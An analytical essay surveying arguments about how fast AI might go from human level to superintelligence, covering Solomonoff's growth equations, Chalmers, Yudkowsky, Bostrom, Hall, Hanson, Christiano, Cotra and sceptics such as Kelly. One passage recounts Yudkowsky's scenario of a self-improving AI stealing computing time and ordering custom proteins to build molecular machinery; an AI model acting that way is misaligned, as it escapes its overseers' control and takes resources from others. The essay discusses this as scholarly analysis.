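To combine the equations, write the second as $dx/dt = Acx$. The first says that $Rx$ is $dc/dt$, so $R\,dx/dt = Ac\,dc/dt$. Integrating both sides from the starting point gives

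$$R(x-1) = \frac{A}{2}(c^2-1)$$

and putting $Rx$ back as $dc/dt$ gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R$$

In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity itself, and each doubling takes equally long. Here the growth is *hyperbolic*: once $c$ is large, the rate is proportional to its square, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so $c$ reaches infinity on a definite date.

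The waiting time $T$ is the integral of $dc$ divided by the right-hand side, from $c = 1$ to infinity. Writing $a = A/2$ and $b = R - A/2$, it comes to

$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{ab}}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{b}{a}}$$

when $R$ is above 0.087. Below that, $b$ is negative, and the formula holds with $|b|$ in place of $b$ and the inverse hyperbolic tangent in place of the arctangent. Working it out exactly gives slightly shorter times than Solomonoff printed.

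| Yearly spending $R$ | Solomonoff's time to infinity | Exact time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

The waits he calculated are 1 or 2% too long, perhaps because he added up the growth in small steps, but the error doesn't affect his argument. The budget has strikingly little effect on the wait. Cutting it to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long.

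Solomonoff used the middle row for his forecast. A budget of $10 million a year buys a tenth of the $100 million community in the first year, so $R = 0.1$. On his assumptions, the machines reach that price in 2025, which puts the infinity point in 2036. Most of the growth comes near the end of those eleven years. By the exact solution, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times that original size after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity point.

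The equations also don't quite fit his milestones. At $c = 1$ computing power doubles every four years, as it did with human researchers alone, so the machines match the humans only when $c = 2$. This puts milestone F near the middle of the eleven years instead of at the beginning, and growth from F to a hundredfold community takes about 5.6 years.

Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He wrote that when a quantity in a scientific theory goes to infinity, the equations have usually stopped being valid before that point. He thought the weak assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. Engineers had sustained that fall only by adopting radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He saw enough new technologies coming to cut the cost by several more factors of ten, but beyond that he had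 only "a faith based on performance of the past". He claimed only that a growth factor of at least 100 within the eleven years was very likely, and he counted that as Milestone G.

Even this is a large claim. Given the relation between $c$ and $x$, computing must become about 8,700 times cheaper in those eleven years for the community to grow to a hundred times its original size. That is on top of the thousandfold fall he expected between 1985 and 2025, so the price has to drop by a factor of nearly nine million in total. This is about seven factors of ten, more than "several" usually suggests.

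Equations of this type can fail when growth slows, as one did for world population. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a 1960 model in which continued hyperbolic growth made the population infinite by 2026. The model fit past growth well enough, but growth later slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Solomonoff's model reaches hundredfold growth so soon before its infinity point that a modest slowdown could delay that growth by years.

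He added two corrections after finishing the paper. A computer equal to a brain might cost 3 to 10 times more than he had assumed. But fewer machines might match the scientific community, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human scientists can exchange only what they can put into words. He expected a machine with $n$ times the processing power to produce much more than $n$ times the science. The corrections partly cancel, but the second adds a benefit of scale that his equations leave out.

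### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In Solomonoff's model, the variable $c$ counts researchers, and each remains about as capable as one human. The explosion comes from their growing number and the falling price of computing. Chalmers distinguishes three processes that people tend to confuse. A *population explosion* multiplies the researchers, a *speed explosion* makes them think faster, and an *intelligence explosion* makes them better at thinking. He credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion and mentions the population explosion in a footnote, although Solomonoff's equations describe the population explosion more directly.

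The simplest version of the speed explosion comes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who later worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, measured in the time the researchers experience. Two years after machines reach human equivalence, they double their speed. They now do two years of work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, and the following ones take six months, three months and so on. The series $2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$ adds up to four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, as Chalmers notes, and its forecast of a singularity by 2021 failed.

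Speed and intelligence can explode separately or together. If each generation of machines is also 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence grow beyond any finite limit within the same four years. Chalmers accepts that this is physically impossible, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits.

His own argument concerns intelligence, and it has three levels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

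1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He chose these periods to be cautious and thought "within years" would not be unreasonable for the later steps. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

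To support the first premise, he points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But he thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware, and wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if developers can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably qualify, since programmers can usually improve a program or a learning method after it first works. Brain emulation (a detailed simulation of a particular brain) does not clearly qualify, because past a certain point, making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent. Emulated researchers on fast hardware could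 still help to find an extendible method.

The third premise uses Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses AI₁ for the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its maker, and $\delta$ for the difference in intelligence between them. If AI₁ can produce an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least $\delta$, and every later machine can do the same, the sequence will eventually reach AI++. The crucial assumption is his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

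We can take 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, as the threshold for AI++. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the sequence passes that threshold in the 49th generation. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a 10% gain yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on. In that case, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

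Figures like these make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale where one system can be "10% more" intelligent than another. Chalmers concedes that anyone can rescale a measure, for instance by taking logarithms, so that an argument which works on the old scale fails on the new one. He also shows that the argument doesn't need general intelligence. It can use any ability for which having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it, and programming skill is a plausible candidate. Other abilities would then explode only to the extent that they depend on programming skill, which Chalmers finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

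### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later asked how much a machine gains by putting its earlier gains back into improving itself, which he calls the *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A machine can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the outcome depends on how much more thinking each round makes possible.

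He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called $k$. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if $k$ is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at $k = 1.0006$, and its output doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before he shut it down.

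The reactor's output grew slowly only because some neutrons arrive late. About 0.6% come from the decay of short-lived fragments, and without those Fermi's $k$ would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought $k$ to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same return per round can double output every two minutes or every tenth of a second, depending on how long each round takes.

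Yudkowsky warns that a reactor is not evidence about minds, but the distinction helps sort the views on takeoff. In Solomonoff's loop, each round depends on computers getting cheaper, which happens over years as engineers introduce new kinds of hardware. An AI that could improve itself by rewriting its programs would not have to wait for this.

The value of $k$ determines which of three scenarios occurs. If $k$ is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so a machine that puts work $w$ into improving itself might gain only $\log(w)$. If it reinvests that gain, it gets $\log(w + \log(w))$, which is hardly more. With a million units of work and natural logarithms, the first return is about 13.8, and reinvesting it adds about 0.00001. Building a machine as clever as the mathematician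 John von Neumann would then change little, because a million von Neumanns would get only slightly more done than one.

If $k$ is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which machines gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson but cautions that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

If $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an "intelligence explosion", the outcome Yudkowsky defends. In his scenario, the first machine to get sustained returns rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on other people's computers, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it can work out the shapes of proteins, order custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within days, and use them to make molecular machinery and then much faster computers.

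His main evidence is human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each large advance from *Australopithecus* to modern humans should have taken ten times as long as the one before, but this did not happen. His second argument is that the people behind all the growth that followed farming, science and computers could not use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could make equivalent changes to itself. This argument seems stronger to me than the first only if one leaves evolution's methods aside.

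Natural selection changes brains by trial and error over thousands of generations. An engineer may find the same steps easier or harder, so the fossil record is only a loose guide to what a machine would face. Part of the scenario, the prediction of protein shapes, has also come true in an unexpected way. Human engineers designed AlphaFold to do it, without a self-improving machine and without setting off an intelligence explosion.

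Yudkowsky does not claim to know $k$. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate which layer of bricks would start the reaction, but nobody understands thinking that well.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* expresses the question as a ratio. As Thorstad reports it,

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

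*Optimisation power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the machine does most of its own design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, the course of the takeoff depends on recalcitrance.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Intelligence grows |
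|---|---|
| Doubles | By the same amount each year |
| Stays the same | Exponentially |
| Halves | Hyperbolically, reaching infinity on a definite date |

The bottom row has the same form as Solomonoff's equation for large $c$. In the hyperbolic model that Thorstad takes from the book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He considers a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely. Solomonoff's 21 years from E to G would count as slow, or nearly so, even though his equations end in infinity.

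The ratio is close to a definition, so the case for a short takeoff depends on Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. One is that programmers could quickly simplify and speed up the first working brain emulation. Another is that a machine trained on a small collection of text could improve by reading the Library of Congress. Thorstad finds both plausible but thinks neither kind of improvement would last long enough to carry a machine far beyond people, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns. Developers have already trained language models on enormous collections of text, so much of the gain from reading came before the last step and can't speed it up.

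### The premise they share

All these arguments assume that designers' ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding further improvements. Solomonoff builds this into the constant $A$, because a given community needs four years to double computing power per dollar whether it is the first doubling or the twentieth. Chalmers states it as the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's argument requires $k$ to stay above 1, and Bostrom's requires recalcitrance to stay low. Good asserts it with the word "unquestionably", and Vinge writes that he sees no reason why progress would not produce still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale.

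Chalmers offers some evidence for the thesis. He argues that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also doubts that the difference was small, since designing a computer is good evidence that Turing was far better at design than other people. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support.

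In computer chess, exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in *Elo rating*, the standard measure of playing strength. Thorstad cites similar results for Go, protein folding and weather prediction. These results seem to be evidence against a short last step. But every 400 Elo points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so the same chess gains are exponential when measured in odds. The chess results show diminishing returns to computing power alone by one natural measure, but they don't show how fast a better player, or a better designer, could find the next improvement.

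Chalmers points out that the premise need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The last step can be short even if the premise fails slightly. If the gain starts at 10% and shrinks by a fiftieth with each generation, instead of halving, the sequence still levels off, but at about 130 times its starting level. It passes 100 times that level after 144 generations, compared with 49 if the gain stayed at 10%. Those 144 generations would take less than three years at one a week, or 144 years at one a year.

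## The view that the transition is gradual and spread across many systems

J. Storrs Hall also expected AI to improve itself, but he thought this improvement would begin at roughly the pace of an ordinary research field, and that an AI could often earn more by doing other work. In *Kinds of Minds*, he sorts AI into four levels and names them with Greek prefixes.

| Level | Prefix means | What the AI can do | What Hall expected to change |
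|---|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | Below | Not quite as much as a person | Little, unless people put it in charge of things that neither they nor it understands |
| Diahuman | Across | Something within the range of human ability | AI attracts money and attention, but life goes on much as before |
| Epihuman | Upon, after | As much as a sizeable company or an academic field | The economy and science grow faster, but no single AI has much effect |
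| Hyperhuman | Over | As much as the whole human race | Human effort becomes a shrinking share of the total |

Two more terms describe kinds of AI that can exist at any level. A *parahuman* AI ("alongside") works closely with people and models how they think. It might be a patient tutor, or an advertising program that can win each customer's trust. An *allohuman* AI ("other") has different senses and, more importantly, different motives. Hall suggested it might resemble Mr Spock or an intelligent ant. He expected the distinction to fade, because a sufficiently advanced AI of either kind could learn the skills it lacked.

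Hall treats the human level as a range because people differ so much. In 2007 he claimed that AI was already entering the bottom of this range, since some people, like the programs of the time, learn poorly and can do only simple jobs that they have been trained to do. AIs at the top of the range, like the brightest people, decide for themselves what they need to learn. "Diahuman" therefore refers primarily to a phase in the development of AI, and only by extension to a particular machine. If Hall was right about when the phase began, it has lasted nearly twenty years. It isn't over by his test, since today's models are still weak at continual learning, according to Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

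Hall thought diahuman AI would not change the human condition much, except perhaps if the phase lasted long enough for falling hardware prices to make human-equivalent robots far cheaper than human labour. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar change in mental work, *cognitive industrialization*, in which the work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity with many interchangeable suppliers, even if the best models stop improving. Hall expected AI to move past the diahuman phase before cheap robots could matter, which now looks like the weaker part of his forecast.

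### A thousand researchers

To get from the human level to the epihuman level, Hall needs only better hardware. He starts with a human-level program that can learn but does not radically improve itself, and runs the same program ten years later on a machine of the same price. He says that Moore's law makes it a thousand times faster, which implies that computing power per dollar doubles every year:

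$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

This was the pace of the 1990s. At Google DeepMind's long-run figure of 1.5 times a year, the same gain would take about 17 years from hardware alone.

Hall writes that at a thousand times human speed, the program could take a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He also says it could read an average book in one second, but that is too fast for a thousandfold speedup, which would reduce a five-hour read to 18 seconds.

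Hall treats this fast program as equivalent to a thousand very bright people working on one project. He tells readers to imagine the ten smartest people they know, without their egos and copied a hundred times each. A single fast mind differs somewhat from such a team, since it has no colleagues to coordinate with, but a week-long laboratory experiment would feel to it like 19 years.

He estimates that about a thousand top people were working on the core questions of AI in 2007. An epihuman AI could therefore probably improve itself about as fast as the field was already improving AI. But it could not earn money from other work while improving itself, so like any business, it would have to decide how much of its capital to reinvest.

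This account agrees with Solomonoff's about what a given number of artificial researchers can do, although the two seem to conflict. In Solomonoff's equations, the rate at which computers improve is proportional to the number of researchers, human and artificial. In both accounts, machines equal to the whole field of human researchers make as much progress as the field does, so progress doubles in speed if the humans keep working too.

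Solomonoff and Hall differ on what the machines work on and what drives hardware improvement. Solomonoff's artificial researchers all work full time on making computing cheaper, and each time its price falls, the same money buys more of them. Hall's AI may do paid work instead, and his hardware improves on a fixed schedule whatever the AI does.

Having Solomonoff's machines do paid work delays runaway growth, but by much less than in proportion to the research time lost. If they spend only a tenth of their time on research, the effect on his equations is the same as cutting the budget to a tenth, and growth becomes infinite after about 21 years instead of 11. If they spend a hundredth, it takes about 34 years. The fixed hardware schedule matters more, because unless the machines' research affects the price of computing, growth stays exponential and never becomes infinite. Hall later returned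 to this model in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI* (2013), where he calls it arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity and offers a revised version.

Hall did expect self-improvement to speed up eventually. His hyperhuman AI consisted of a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs, equivalent to about a million researchers, and he thought it would soon begin to improve itself significantly faster than people could. On his hardware schedule, the second thousandfold increase would take another ten years, though a rich owner could get there sooner by buying a thousand machines. Going from human-level to hyperhuman AI would therefore take about twenty years, close to the 21 years Solomonoff allowed from human-level problem solving to his last milestone.

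### Could one project outrun the world?

Hall's epihuman AIs do not change the balance of power because each is only one company-sized participant among many. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for this assumption at length. He calls the alternative a *local* intelligence explosion. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture, and the team and its AI then quickly pull ahead.

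Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog they shared, mostly in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagines a venture capitalist considering UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep its improvements secret and keep refining the tools until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson points out that tools have always helped to make better tools, but bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. He counts no more than three in history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Few investors would believe UberTool's plan, and he asks why a small team with a self-improving AI should be more believable.

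Hanson's real-life example is Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that effective tools require both a few key insights and thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

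He also says the best competitor gets further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less far ahead when rivals can learn what it is doing or use the same standards. The first successful form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form. The first farmers and the first industrial countries gained much less over their neighbours, mainly, he thinks, because information had become harder to keep secret.

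Yudkowsky accepted every condition on the list and added others, including *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

Yudkowsky's fuller answer, from June 2008, distinguishes a process of design from the things it produces. Evolution designed cats, for example, but cats did not change how evolution works. Rarely, a product of evolution did change the process, as sex did, and everything afterwards went faster. Writing and science improved human thinking without changing the brain, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the designer as well as the designs. Yudkowsky argued that nothing like this had happened since life began, so past growth rates were a poor guide to what would follow.

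Hanson replied by testing this theory against history. If changes to the designer matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but he found that all three raised it by similar amounts. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to help farmers. These are fair points, but three transitions are a small sample, and none involved a mind rewriting itself.

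Hanson noticed at the time that Yudkowsky's argument explains why growth might be fast better than it explains why one project would get all of it. Rivals could also build self-improving AI, so the first project wins only if it finishes before they catch up. A month's lead would be decisive if the last step takes a week, but would matter much less if it takes five years. Much of the disagreement about how many systems will share the change therefore comes from disagreement about its speed.

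Even so, Hanson expected fast change. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought the next great innovation would bring an economy that doubles every month. At that rate, the economy would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson considered a change gradual if no single project would control it.

### Tests that do not depend on a definition of AGI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that Bostrom's categories of slow, moderate and fast takeoff do not make clear when a takeoff has happened. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and proposes a test based on world output. The takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, output would double over eight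 years before it first doubled over two.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, since otherwise a sudden one-year doubling would usually count as a four-year doubling too. If the economy grew normally until an AI project made it double within a year, the takeoff would be fast.

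Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, looked for similar jumps in the past, using longer periods to suit slower growth. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled over the 1,200 years before, because it had declined after 1200. It had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in that year. Someone who applied the test carelessly could therefore mistake a recovery from a slump for a fast takeoff caused by a change in technology.

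Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a somewhat weaker AI before anyone built an extremely powerful one, and he thought even the weaker one would transform the economy. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

Christiano thinks the best argument against a gradual transition comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees are biologically close to humans, but a group of humans can do vastly more. If an AI slightly short of AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use, and the world will change only when AGI arrives. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for skill at science, whereas developers will try to make each version of AI as useful as they can. This is a good reason to expect useful AI before superintelligence,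 but we can't infer from it how many years will separate them.

A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test can still be very short, and explosive in Solomonoff's sense. If output grows hyperbolically, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. But the later doublings take only four years in total, as in Yudkowsky's example of the speed explosion, so output becomes infinite eight years after the four-year doubling began. Real growth would stop short of this.

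*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point by comparing AI progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still terrifying to ski down. In the forecaster Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called this wording disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from today. Christiano's claim does hold if the date of superintelligence is fixed, since a slow takeoff then means more disruption before that date. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the date isn't fixed, because it depends on the same beliefs about how AI improves.

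Another weakness of world output as a measure is that it combines what AI can do with how widely people use it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They treat the speed of capability gains and the speed of adoption as two different disputes. A laboratory might get from AGI to superintelligence in a few days while hospitals and building firms take years to adopt the technology. That takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's definition, but the economy might still complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling.

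In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the effects of AI, proposes measuring the speed of takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved things like batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft over the last twenty years. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. The speed of takeoff is how many years of progress at the old human pace the fields then make in each calendar year.

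She uses this measure to compare three views:

- **Fast takeoff.** AI research automates itself and produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new AI then makes centuries of technical progress in months, weeks or even days.
- **Slow takeoff.** AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. People see changes in physical technology earlier, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.
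- **No takeoff.** AI makes research modestly faster, or merely keeps it from slowing down.

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold the third view, even if they expect AGI soon. She adds that the earliest forecasts of AGI often set a low bar for what counts as AGI, which makes the expected takeoff look longer. Her measure avoids some of this confusion because nobody has to decide which machine counts as a superintelligence. It is also relevant to how much power a lead in AI would give a country. If a six-month lead in AI puts a country centuries ahead in weapons, that country can probably impose its will on the others.

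The measure would be hard to apply, since there is no obvious way to add a year of progress in batteries to a year of progress in spacecraft. It would also give little warning of a fast takeoff, in which physical technology would barely advance until the AI was already far beyond human ability. World output would probably change late too.

### Four routes that can run together

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. AI could follow several of them at once, and progress on one could speed up the others.

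The first is scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models. Performance has so far improved fairly predictably with scale, but nobody knows whether this will continue beyond AGI. More computing power could also run more copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. Hall similarly argues that hardware turns one human-level program into the equivalent of a research field.

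Another route is a *paradigm shift*, such as a completely new architecture or training method. Researchers would probably look harder for one if scaling stopped working. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to forecast. They distinguish paradigm shifts from additions to current methods, such as better memory, and think AGI itself will require some of these additions.

Superintelligence could also emerge from a collective of AGI systems, none of which is superintelligent by itself. The systems might form automated companies, or trade services in a market that nobody designed as a whole. Organisations of AI systems could be easier to direct than human ones, with fewer layers of management, because an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But human groups benefit from their members' different skills as well as from their numbers, and it is unclear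 whether many copies of one model would have the same advantage.

The last route, *recursive improvement*, can work in three ways. AI can write better programs and design better chips, a process Genewein and colleagues compare to genetic evolution. It can produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems, much as people pass on knowledge through books. Groups of AI systems can also divide their work and use the resources they save to support more specialists. Human abilities have recently grown mostly in the second and third ways because genes change slowly, but an AI can change its own program quickly. Genewein and colleagues think the result could be explosive growth, an early plateau or anything in between.

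Only the last route needs AI to improve AI, and even that one doesn't require a single machine to do all the work. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that the arrival of AGI may bring a series of transformative changes, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. They think this may be more likely than one great jump.

They do not suggest that these changes would be far apart. Their picture assumes that AI progress keeps accelerating after AGI. At the rates they estimate, better hardware and algorithms together would make a fixed task a thousand times cheaper in about five years, half the time Hall allowed for his thousandfold gain.

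## The sceptical views: no single scale of intelligence and no early arrival

Sceptics about superintelligence doubt different things. Kevin Kelly doubts that anyone can rank machines and people on one scale. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves doubted that researchers would learn enough about the mind to match it by 2045, Kurzweil's date. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a very capable machine would change the world quickly. These arguments are independent, so each needs to be tested separately.

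### Many dimensions

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) lists five assumptions behind the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon and answers each with his own claim.

| Assumption | Kelly's answer |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| Engineers will make AI general-purpose, like human intelligence | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
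| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly suggests trying to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, to show that there is no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet it is dim in most other ways. He thinks each AI will likewise be far ahead of people in some kinds of thinking and behind in others.

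He is right that such profiles have no natural order. If biologists scored the gorilla and the squirrel on ten abilities and each scored higher on some, nobody could rank them overall without first deciding how much each ability counts. But a mind that scores higher on all ten is ahead however one weighs them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a machine to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, which is nearly this case, so it doesn't need a single scale.

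Kelly himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", a meaningful claim that could turn out to be false. He bases it on an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will always lose to specialists. This may well be true, but a superintelligence has to beat people, not specialised machines. A phone is a mediocre camera and calculator, but it still does arithmetic better than its owner. A general system can also use specialised programs, such as a chess program to analyse a chess position.

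The ten-faculty test that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed could show whether Kelly is right. His prediction would be wrong if one machine outperformed nearly everyone in the human sample on every faculty, but machines that kept gaining some faculties only by losing others would be good evidence for his trade-offs.

### A scale for all computable tasks

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a measure that does put every mind on one scale. Genewein and colleagues, who include both men, describe it as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. In symbols, an agent $\pi$ has the score

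$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\mu$ is a task and $V$ is the agent's expected reward in it, scaled between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the task's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Every extra bit halves a task's weight, so a 20-bit task counts about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one.

The weights can change which mind ranks higher. In an imagined world with only two tasks, one of 3 bits and one of 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Mind A scores 0.5 on the simpler task and 0.9 on the other, while mind B scores 0.7 and 0.3. A has the better plain average, 0.7 against 0.5. On the Legg-Hutter measure B scores higher, about 0.097 against 0.091, because it does better on the simpler task, which has the larger weight.

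Intelligence can therefore have any number of dimensions and still be ranked on a single scale, once someone fixes the weights. Kelly could answer that the ranking then comes from the weights. Favouring simple tasks has some justification, since it follows the old rule of preferring simple explanations, but a task's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which varies with the programming language. Switching to a language that needs seven more bits for one task, and no more for another, changes their relative weight by a factor of 128.

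Nobody can use the measure as a test because it covers infinitely many tasks, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for each. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, is also incomputable, so real machines can only approach its score. Genewein and colleagues say their use of the score is "not literal". They consider limiting it to tasks of human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal.

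AIXI also bears on Kelly's maxim. A specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually as the set grows broader. A general mind that outperforms specialists over a wide enough range is therefore logically possible, but engineers may not be able to build one, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and theirs is limited.

### Silicon, limits and experiments

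Kelly also argues that the material a computer is made of matters when it has to think in real time. He accepts that any computer can in principle carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time. Without these, he argues, the only way to get very human-like thought is to run it on something like human tissue. He jokes that this is hardly worth doing, since people can already make a human in nine months. The argument counts against copying the brain in silicon, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence, since the large, complex and alien minds Kelly expects from silicon could still be superintelligent. Language models have also made it harder to believe that human-like thought needs something like human tissue. Genewein and colleagues observe that training on human data seems to produce models that can reason with human abstractions, though they doubt that this removes every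 difference.

Kelly points out that temperature, space and speed are all finite, and asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. His own examples count against this, because calculators and search engines have long surpassed people at arithmetic and memory. Machines might have less room to surpass us at judging character or telling a good joke. The Legg-Hutter score also has a maximum, so its inventors can agree that intelligence is finite. The arguments for an intelligence explosion require only that the limit be some way above human level.

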